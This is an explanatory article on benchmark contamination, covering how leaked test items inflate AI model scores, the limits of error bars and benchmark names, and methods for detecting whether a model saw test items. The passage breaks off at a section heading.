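# Overconfidence from benchmark scores: when a high score stops reflecting what a model can do

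## What a benchmark score says and how memorised items raise it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task is called an item and comes with a reference answer or a test that checks the solution. In the simplest case, the score is the percentage of items the model gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, breaks GSM8K, a typical benchmark, into three parts: an ability that can't be observed directly (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (grade-school word problems with short answers) and a scoring rule (the answer has to match the reference exactly).

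Most of the models people test this way are language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of it, called the training data. Much of that text comes from the web. Researchers also publish benchmarks there so that others can run them, and other people copy and discuss the questions. So a test item, or something equivalent to it, can end up in the training data of a model that somebody later tests on that item. This is called exposure, or contamination in most of the literature. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) counts paraphrases, the document a question came from, and discussions of the benchmark as exposure, as well as word-for-word copies.

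If a student sees a chemistry exam beforehand, their mark is no longer good evidence that they are good at chemistry, though they might be. The examiner can't tell from the mark alone how much seeing the exam early raised it.

### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a model answers 330 of 500 maths questions, a score of 66%. People use a number like that to support at least four different claims:

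1. The model answered 330 of these 500 questions.
2. It would answer about 66% of other questions like them.
3. It has the ability the benchmark is named for, say mathematical reasoning.
4. It will do well at the job somebody wants to give it.

In its *New Report*, NIST, the US standards agency, uses "benchmark accuracy" to mean accuracy on the questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" to mean accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one percentage without making clear which they mean.

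Inferring a named ability from a score is a bigger leap than inferring performance on similar questions. It depends on construct validity, a term from psychological testing for the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark that contains only arithmetic word problems. A model could legitimately earn a high score on it and still be very poor at causal or spatial reasoning. Inferring how well a model will perform in practical use is a further leap. The same chapter describes a hypothetical model that gets 95% on medical questions from textbooks and is then used in a clinic, where the information is noisy and ambiguous.

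Benchmark makers often leave readers to infer what a score shows about a model's abilities. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity (that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure), and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

A model that saw the benchmark's questions in training still answered 330 of them, but the score is a poor guide to how it would do on other questions, since a stored answer to one problem is not much use on a different one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, warns that systems may score higher after training on a benchmark's contents, or even just its format, than they would on unseen data. Anyone who uses such an inflated score to draw conclusions about the model's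 ability or its deployment is starting from a number that is too high.

### Storing an answer and using it

By 2022 researchers knew that models had often seen benchmark items during training. GPT-3's developers had flagged more than 90% of the datasets they tested it on as possibly contaminated. When they compared its scores on clean and contaminated data, the difference was large in some cases and negligible in others. But they had no controlled comparison, because they could not afford to retrain the model without the leaked items.

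Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, ran small-scale experiments with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. They first pretrained it on general text from Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of one task. In most of their experiments the task was SST-5, in which the model sorts sentences into five grades of sentiment.

They split the test items at random into two sets. They mixed one set, with the correct labels attached, into the Wikipedia text used for pretraining and kept the other set out. Because the split was random, neither set should be harder, so a gap in accuracy between them has to come from exposure or from luck, which averaging over repeated runs reduces.

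They then compared the model's performance on seen and unseen items twice. After pretraining, they blanked out the label and checked how much more often the model filled in the right one for seen items. This gap was their measure of memorisation, meaning whether the model had stored the answer in a form it could retrieve. After fine-tuning, they gave the model the actual task and compared its accuracy on the two sets again. This second gap was their measure of exploitation, the extra right answers the model got because it had seen the items before.

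When Magar and Schwartz put 200 copies of the data in the pretraining text, memorisation reached 60 percentage points and exploitation almost 40. When they used 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one, so the model had stored a fair number of labels that barely helped it on the task.

The opposite mismatch also occurred when the leaked items came early in pretraining. Exploitation went as high as 17 points and exceeded the memorisation score, which suggests that the fill-in-the-blank test misses some of what a model has stored. When the items came late, memorisation stayed fairly high and exploitation vanished. So showing that a model can reproduce a test answer doesn't establish how many points that answer added, and a model that can't reproduce it may still have gained points from the leak.

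Magar and Schwartz acknowledged that their findings might not carry over to modern models. They fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and their models were weak. On unseen SST-5 items, the base-size models scored between 34% and 37%, while a standard BERT of the same size scored 45%. Later groups have repeated the comparison of seen and unseen items with larger models, though none close in size to a commercial model.

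Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and scattered items from seven benchmarks through the training data. Their largest model scored 52% on items that were not in its training data, 68% on items that appeared four times, 82% on those that appeared twelve times and 95% on those that appeared 144 times. The effect faded with further training. Adding four copies of some benchmark items to the training data of a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after ordinary training for 13% of the remaining schedule.

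Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that a single copy of an item in the training data could raise accuracy on some benchmarks. The models mostly got no better at unseen items from the same benchmarks, so they had memorised answers and gained very little skill. A few copies seem to raise scores much less on problems where the model must write out a whole solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found almost no effect on competition maths scores at ten copies or fewer and a sharp jump at around 100. The gain vanished when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers. However, their largest model had only 344 million parameters, and they caution that the thresholds may shift with scale.

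Larger models memorise items from fewer copies, but training on more clean text weakens this memorisation. The leading commercial models are large and trained on a lot of clean text, so it would be rash to assume that any of these figures apply to them.

### How much recall adds to a score

Simple arithmetic shows how memorised items raise a score. Let *a* be the model's true ability, meaning the share of items it would answer correctly with no exposure to them. Let *e* be the share of items that were in its training data. Among the exposed items that the model would otherwise have failed, let *x* be the share it now gets right by recall.

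On unexposed items the model scores *a*. On exposed items it scores *a* plus a fraction *x* of the remaining 1 − *a*. Weight the two groups by their size, and the published score is:

**score = *a* + *e*(1 − *a*)*x***

The second term is the inflation. For the 500-question benchmark, take a true ability of 60%, exposure of 30% and recall of 50%:

- Without any leak, the model would answer 300 of the 500 items.
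- The training data contained 150 of the items.
- The model would have answered 90 of those 150 anyway and failed 60.
- It recalls the answers to half of the 60, which adds 30 right answers.
- The total is 330 out of 500, or 66%.

In this example, leaking 30% of the benchmark adds only six points because the model could already answer most of the leaked questions. Even perfect recall would add only twelve. A stronger model has less to gain. At a true ability of 90%, the same exposure and recall add 1.5 points. Contamination can also distort rankings, since a clean model with a true ability of 64% would score 64% and rank below the contaminated model despite being more capable.

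Results from Bordt and colleagues suggest that a recall rate of 50% is realistic when test items are deliberately added to the training data. Their largest model failed about 48% of unseen items, and training on four copies of each item raised its accuracy by about 15.5 points, so *x* was roughly 0.32. The same calculation gives 0.63 for twelve copies and 0.90 for 144. The rate could be near zero for a model trained on the items only once, early in a very long training run.

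The formula assumes that exposed and unexposed items are equally hard. Magar and Schwartz ensured this on average by choosing the leaked items at random. Items exposed on the web may differ in difficulty from the rest, perhaps because people copy the famous easy ones most. If the model would have answered 80% of the exposed items correctly without recall, with its overall ability still at 60%, recall corrects only 30 of the 150 and adds three points instead of six. If the exposed items were unusually hard and the model would have answered only 40% of them correctly, recall adds nine points.

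The formula makes two other simplifications. It leaves out cases where recall lowers a score. In one test by Wei and colleagues, models that had seen items in a multiple-choice format did worse on them in a fill-in format as the number of copies grew. The formula also keeps *a* the same after the leak, although a model might learn something general from the leaked items. The small gains on unseen items in those experiments suggest that this effect is usually minor, at least for models of that size.

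The more serious limitation is that we can't work out true ability from the score alone. A score of 66% is consistent with a true ability of 60% and the leak above, a true ability of 66% and no leak, or a true ability of 50% with 40% exposure and 80% recall. The formula has three unknowns and we know only the score, so estimating the inflation requires other evidence, such as the training data, altered versions of the items, or new items.

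### What the error bar covers

Some careful publishers print an error bar next to the score, and it is easy to take this for protection against the problem. It deals with something else. A benchmark of 500 questions is a sample, and a different 500 of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. The standard error estimates the typical size of that wobble. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that are simply right or wrong, where *s* is the score and *n* the number of items:

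**standard error = √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)**

A score of 66% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 62% to 70%.

The formula assumes that the questions were drawn independently and at random from a much larger pool, so its error bar applies to the claim about similar questions. NIST points out that it is too wide for performance on these exact 500, because the choice of questions then adds no uncertainty. The error bar can also be too narrow when several questions depend on the same passage of text. A model tends to get those questions right or wrong together, so the 500 questions provide less information than 500 independent ones would. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

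Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, a two-point gap between two models on a few thousand items is often within statistical noise.

But none of it corrects for inflation. In the worked example, the true ability is 60%, which falls outside the 95% interval of 62% to 70%. Running the test again won't help much, because a model that has firmly memorised 30 answers will tend to recall them again. A bigger benchmark won't help much either. With 5,000 items and the same shares of exposure and recall, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and the interval narrows to between 64.7% and 67.3%, but the score is still six points too high.

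## Why readers trust a published score too far

Published scores usually come without error bars, which would at least show readers that a score is uncertain. Readers get a model's name, a benchmark's name and a percentage, and have to work out for themselves what the model can do.

Readers often conclude too much from a published score, and leaked test items are only one reason. The benchmark's name suggests a broad ability, people repeat the score without mentioning the test conditions, and readers then treat it like a person's exam mark. Researchers have documented the first of these steps fairly well, but there is less evidence for the other two.

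### Names broader than the items

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that benchmarks of "general" abilities contain a finite set of tasks but have names that cover far more. They compare these benchmarks to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but it has rooms for particular things, such as carrots and things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

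Their two main cases are ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs in which a model has to name the object, and GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of English-language tasks. ImageNet's creators wrote that it offered "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and people outside computer vision later cited ImageNet results as progress towards general-purpose AI. GLUE's creators presented it as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding.

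To support a claim about language understanding in general, a test's makers should have a theory of what that ability consists of and choose tasks to match. Raji and colleagues found that the tasks looked more like whatever the developers had available. Success is then evidence about those tasks, and nobody can say how much of the wider ability they cover. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful but object to the claims of generality. Their position paper relies on a few cases, however, and they didn't measure how many readers took the benchmarks' names literally.

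A review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues suggests how common the problem is. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and narrowed them down by keyword and with a language model. Then 29 experts made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each benchmark. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered something whose meaning researchers dispute, such as "harmlessness". That left only about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. More than a fifth had no definition at all, so readers can't look up what the score is supposed to measure.

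Many benchmarks also reuse existing questions. About 43% took at least some of their items from earlier benchmarks, and 38% used human exams or other existing material. Older items have had more time to leak into training data. They also keep features that suited their original purpose. AIME, an American maths competition that many developers use as a benchmark, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles harder arithmetic.

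Poor design can also make a score too low. About a fifth of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, so a model can lose points for formatting even when its answer is correct.

These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only what benchmark makers wrote, not how other people later passed the scores on to readers.

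### Scores without their conditions

A model's score can depend heavily on how it was tested. The testers chose the instructions, the number of attempts, the tools the model could use and how many worked examples it saw first. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reviews earlier work reporting that changes as small as reordering the answer options can shift model rankings substantially.

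A slide leaves out most of the details behind a score. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that technology CEOs now recite their MMLU scores to shareholders. MMLU is a set of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. A shareholder who hears "90% on MMLU" may not know that the model picked from four options, or that guessing would have earned about 25%. Companies use coding scores in much the same way when they launch products.

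Benchmark scores may influence people who have never looked at one. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one of them said these accounted for 90% of their usage. Five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards, the public tables that rank models by score. A colleague's tip that some model is "the best one for coding" may well have started with a benchmark result that somebody saw, but this is a guess, since the interviewers didn't trace where the recommendations came from.

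### Judging a model as if it were a person

If someone passes a university physics exam, it's safe to assume they can do long division, because we have learned which abilities tend to come together in people. Abilities come together differently in language models, so the same kind of assumption can be badly wrong about them.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. They then showed each person how the model had answered a different question and asked for a revised estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two popular sets of benchmarks, and they collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

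For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model answer one didn't change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. They didn't think, for example, that its answer to a question about a sitcom had any bearing on its arithmetic. So the researchers steered the survey towards pairs where people did revise their estimates, and some of those revisions were wrong. Respondents who saw a correct answer to an economics calculation became more confident that the model would get a line of plain arithmetic right, but Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, got the economics right and the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked players' positions correctly in one football puzzle but not in another with almost the same wording.

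Mistakes like these can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is better by any benchmark. But suppose its user sees it handle the hard calculus, concludes that it can do all maths, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. It gets 67% right. The user of the first model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic, so it gets 100% right.

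To see how often this might matter, the researchers trained a small language model on the survey to predict people's beliefs, and compared the predictions with what eight real models got right. Let *b* be the believed chance that the model answers a question correctly. A pair of questions earns *b* points if the model is in fact right and *α*(1 − *b*) points if it is wrong, where *α* is the weight on mistakes. They then divided the total by the maximum possible. The weight corresponds to a rule for when to use the model:

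**use the model if *b* ≥ *α*/(1 + *α*)**

With *α* = 1, people use the model whenever they think it has at least an even chance of being right, while with *α* = 99 they want to be 99% sure. GPT-4 did best of the eight models at *α* = 1, with 0.569, but worst at *α* = 99, with 0.379. The small model Alpaca did best at *α* = 99, with 0.392.

Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models can induce false confidence. The reversal is weak evidence for that, because the gap is only 0.013 and the estimate comes from 500 sampled pairs. The same figures better support the conclusion that people tended to expect both models to succeed on questions they failed. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so GPT-4's result of 0.379 implies that people would have given it roughly a 62% chance on the questions it failed. For Alpaca, the figure is about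 61%.

This experiment tested reactions to single answers from models that are now old. A benchmark score summarises hundreds or thousands of answers, so people who read one might judge the model better, or the extra precision might only make them more confident. Experiments that show people a benchmark score and ask them to predict what the model can do seem to be rare. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) comes fairly close. Participants made 40 predictions with help from an AI, and the researchers told them it was right 8 times out of 10. But that figure described the same task, so participants didn't have to generalise from it to other tasks.

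### What practitioners do with scores

Interviews suggest that people who work with AI read benchmark scores with some scepticism. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few took a score as an absolute measure of what a model could do.

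A low score could stop a model's release or end a project, but a high score wasn't enough to secure a release. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry, with people more likely to revise their beliefs after a wrong answer than after a right one. One software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark. Another interviewee compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing two people's health. Many of the product and policy staff built their own tests or had people try the model out.

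Academics were more trusting. One research team lead said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published, and for some researchers a higher number was itself the goal. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score as the main way to justify a new method in machine learning. A researcher can therefore doubt what a benchmark measures and still have to report the score. The eight researchers in Sadeghi and colleagues' study similarly distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

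So not everybody takes scores at face value. But this evidence comes from interviews with small groups of specialists about their own habits, and Hardy and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and social media. People who have thought hard about benchmarks are probably more likely to volunteer for such interviews. The shareholders and patients who hear the same numbers second-hand might be much less careful.

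### Good scores, poor results and no leak

A medical experiment shows how far a sound score can mislead about practical use. Andrew Bean, who also led the benchmark review, ran it with a different team and reported it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that a good answer might mention. The scenarios were new, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

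The researchers first gave the full scenarios to the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of these models or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

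People with a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The group without one chose the right response about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The conversations show where the models' knowledge failed to reach users. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left out information the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete message. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these suggestions were correct. Users had to choose among them, and many chose a wrong one or ignored a correct one.

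Across models and scenarios, scores on a medical benchmark had little correlation with how well users did. The team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't solve this either, since the simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time.

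The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants were also reading about an illness rather than suffering from one. And the models' own choice of response was mediocre, so the users were not solely responsible for their poor choices. But these limitations can't easily explain the fall from about 95% to under 35% on naming conditions. The models had the medical knowledge that the exam questions test. Helping a worried person with no medical training also requires getting the right information from them and making sure they take in the answer, which multiple-choice questions don't test.

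### Rankings can hold when scores don't

Hardy and colleagues' interviewees trusted benchmarks mainly for comparing models. Evidence from image recognition suggests that this was reasonable, at least there.

By 2019 researchers had been tuning models to the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, and many suspected that the scores had become meaningless. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original process as closely as they could, taking photos from the same website and period and giving labellers the same instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best model fell from 83% to 72%.

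But the order of the models barely changed. The original leader slipped to third, the model in fourth place rose to first, and AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, stayed in 64th place. A straight line fits the results well:

**new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2**

A drop in score on new test items doesn't prove that a model memorised the old ones. A model with 70% on the old images would get about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get about 68.6%, so the ten-point lead grows to about 11 points. If the newer models had only adapted to the old test images, their lead should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original scores almost exactly by choosing only the easiest candidate images.

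Hardt argues from results like these that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. He also cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers designed to differ from ImageNet in almost everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses of a benchmark. A benchmark can be a reliable compass, ordering models correctly, without being a reliable certificate, because the level of the score may be wrong or it may measure something other than the ability in its name. People who defend benchmarks usually have the ordering in mind, while critics object to their use as certificates, so both can be right about the same benchmark.

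The argument is weaker for language models, as Hardt says. The ImageNet models trained on the same images, so comparing them was fair. Language model developers each use their own mix of data, mostly undisclosed, so one model may have trained on far more examples of a given kind of question than another.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) ranked 61 language models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.51, which means a pair of benchmarks put two models in the same order about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even between the two maths benchmarks, tau was only 0.56.

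The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice questions before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.74, which means that two benchmarks ranked about 87% of model pairs in the same order. Agreement between the maths benchmarks rose to 0.82. Unequal preparation therefore seems to explain a good part of the disagreement.

This is more encouraging for researchers than for buyers. All 61 models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards, and few buyers can retrain every model they are considering. It's also not obvious that they should want to, because someone who uses a model without retraining it benefits from any practice it has had at their kind of task, provided the model learned a skill and didn't just memorize the test answers.

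According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt currently thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

### The cost of too much doubt

Even so, discounting every impressive score would often have been a mistake over the past two years. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly.

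Todd's forecasts were among the more bullish, but several were still too low. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

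Todd gives two reasons that bear on how to read a score. He had seen a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but on the curve progress was following, it was as big a step as 10% to 20%. He had also assumed there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new mathematical ideas. This is a natural way to discount a benchmark, and it led him to give AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, by December 2027. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer for when this would happen was around 2054.

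Some forecasts were too low, but *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%. The scenario was unusually aggressive to begin with, though.

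Using benchmark results to show that people underestimated AI is also somewhat circular. If test items had leaked into the training data, scores would have risen faster than abilities, and the forecasters would look worse than they were. Todd's other evidence doesn't have this problem. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed that by July. A model that solved a previously unsolved maths problem could not have found the solution in its training data.

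## Finding out whether a model saw the test items and what that added

Nearly every benchmark item has a known answer, and the question and answer are often both on the web. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the model trained on the items and, if so, how much that raised its score. Finding signs of exposure is much easier than working out how many points it added.

### How items leak

Many test items were on the web before anyone put them in a benchmark. Maths websites publish AIME problems with worked solutions, and SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes its tasks from public software projects on GitHub. A developer can keep every copy of such a benchmark out of the training data and still train on the pages it came from.

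Other leaks start after the benchmark is published. People upload copies, often with solutions attached, and build new quizzes and benchmarks from the old questions. Papers and blog posts quote items as examples. In *Infini-gram Mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a research paper that quotes a question from OpenbookQA, a school science benchmark, with the answer filled in. The question is what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the answer is a gecko.

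Test items can also leak through translations. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model on translations of English benchmarks raised its scores on the English originals.

Test items may be hardest to trace when they enter through synthetic data, the text written by other models that developers use as part of the training data. If the model that wrote the text had memorised a test item, it could reproduce the item there, perhaps with new names or wording. A developer who had removed every web copy would then reintroduce the item without knowing.

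### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for the test items. Xu and colleagues built a tool, Infini-gram mini, that finds exact strings of characters in 46 terabytes of text, usually within seconds. They used it to check up to 1,000 test items from each of 24 benchmarks. They split each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and called the item dirty if at least 80% of the pieces appeared anywhere in a given collection of text.

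The table gives the percentage of dirty items for some of the benchmarks. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are public collections of training text, the first running to 2020 and the second to 2022. The last two columns are single crawls of the web.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (college-level questions) | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
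| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The highest rate, 40.1% for SQuAD, is less worrying than it looks because Xu and colleagues searched for the passages in reading-comprehension benchmarks rather than the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia. The 10% for AIME 2024 is three problems out of 30. SQuAD's rate also rose from 2.7% in one crawl to 33% in the next, so a low rate in one crawl is little reassurance when developers combine many of them.

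Xu and colleagues used a language model to check whether the answers had leaked too. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, and 10.9% appeared with no answer. In the January 2025 crawl, 30.2% of the dirty items appeared with no answer.

Finding a test item in a text collection doesn't prove that a model trained on it unless the developer used that collection. Most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so for their models, a match in a public crawl shows only that the item was available to collect.

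An exact search also misses a lot. Infini-gram mini treats capital and small letters as different, so even small changes can break a match, and Yang and colleagues have shown that string searches can miss reworded items altogether. The results also depend on the matching rule. Xu and colleagues found no dirty items in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, in any of the four collections. But Bordt and colleagues report that Meta searched its own training data with its own rule and estimated that contamination might have added up to 14 points to Llama 3's HellaSwag score.

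An embedding search can find some semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose or solve the same problem as a test item in different words or code. A separate model turns each test item and training passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator then reads the test items alongside the training passages with the closest embeddings. A later section describes some semantic duplicates from the training data of the Olmo models.

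Comparing embeddings also requires the training data and enough computing power to embed all of it, and someone has to decide which pairs are close enough to count as matches. For example, a problem about three boxes of 12 pencils and one about three trays of 12 rolls need the same multiplication. Thousands of other problems do too, and a model that learned to multiply from them has learned something useful.

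Training on one benchmark's answers can raise a model's score on another. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, and its accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. An evaluator who searched that training data only for ARC-Challenge questions could easily have missed the cause.

### Completing a truncated question

Most evaluators don't have the training data, so they have to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw the test items. One way is to give the model the start of a test question and see whether it produces the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, which had very high scores on maths benchmarks.

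One problem in MATH-500 is to find how many integers *n* greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the first 40% of the question, which stops before any mention of 2²⁴. The model wrote out the rest word for word and solved the problem correctly, getting 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, wrote a different problem, about divisors, and answered 16.

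The next table gives the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly. Qwen here is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the version for maths.

| Benchmark | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

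A model is very unlikely to guess the last 40% of a maths problem word for word in more than half of 500 cases. Qwen's failure on the two newer benchmarks strengthens the case that it had seen the test problems. If it were just good at predicting how maths problems end, it should have completed some of the newer ones too.

The 80% columns show why the newer benchmarks are needed. Both models completed a few AIME 2025 problems, which came out after the models did, so those endings must have been guessable. AIME problems often end with a stock phrase such as "find *m* + *n*". An evaluator who shows most of the question and has no newer items to check against could mistake correct guesses for memory.

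This check requires only sending the model text and reading its output. It works best on models that simply continue a text, since a chatbot may ask for the rest of the question instead. A model that fails to complete the items may still have benefited from seeing them. Magar and Schwartz found that leaked items could raise accuracy by more than their recall test suggested. OpenAI has also probed models for memorised details of SWE-bench Verified (covered in a later section).

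A success doesn't show that the model's score came from memory, either. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen reached the right answer 53.6% of the time, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. But in the 2²⁴ example, Qwen may have recalled the rest of the question and then solved it, and it might have solved the full question without having seen it before.

Exposure to test items can also mislead people about training methods. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its good answers, but earlier researchers had reported that Qwen's maths scores rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues saw the same on MATH-500. When they generated new arithmetic problems, Qwen improved reliably only with correct rewards. They concluded that random rewards had helped Qwen recall memorised answers. That is plausible, but the new problems were also a different kind of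 task, and much of the gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the test's chat format.

### The order of the questions

Oren and colleagues devised a test that uses the order of the questions in a benchmark file. If that order is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order.

The evaluator gives the model the list of test items in its original order and in, say, 99 random orders, and compares the probability the model assigns to each version. If the original order gets a higher probability than all 99 random orders, the chance of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Braun considers this the most statistically careful of the methods that work without the training data.

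The evaluator needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text they choose, which many commercial services don't provide. A positive result is strong evidence that the model trained on the file in its original order. It doesn't show which items the model memorized or whether training on them raised its score. The test also misses paraphrases, copies in a different order or format, and items that leaked one at a time. And if the benchmark's makers sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, a model might assign the original order a higher probability even if it never trained on the file.

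### Familiar text and repetitive answers

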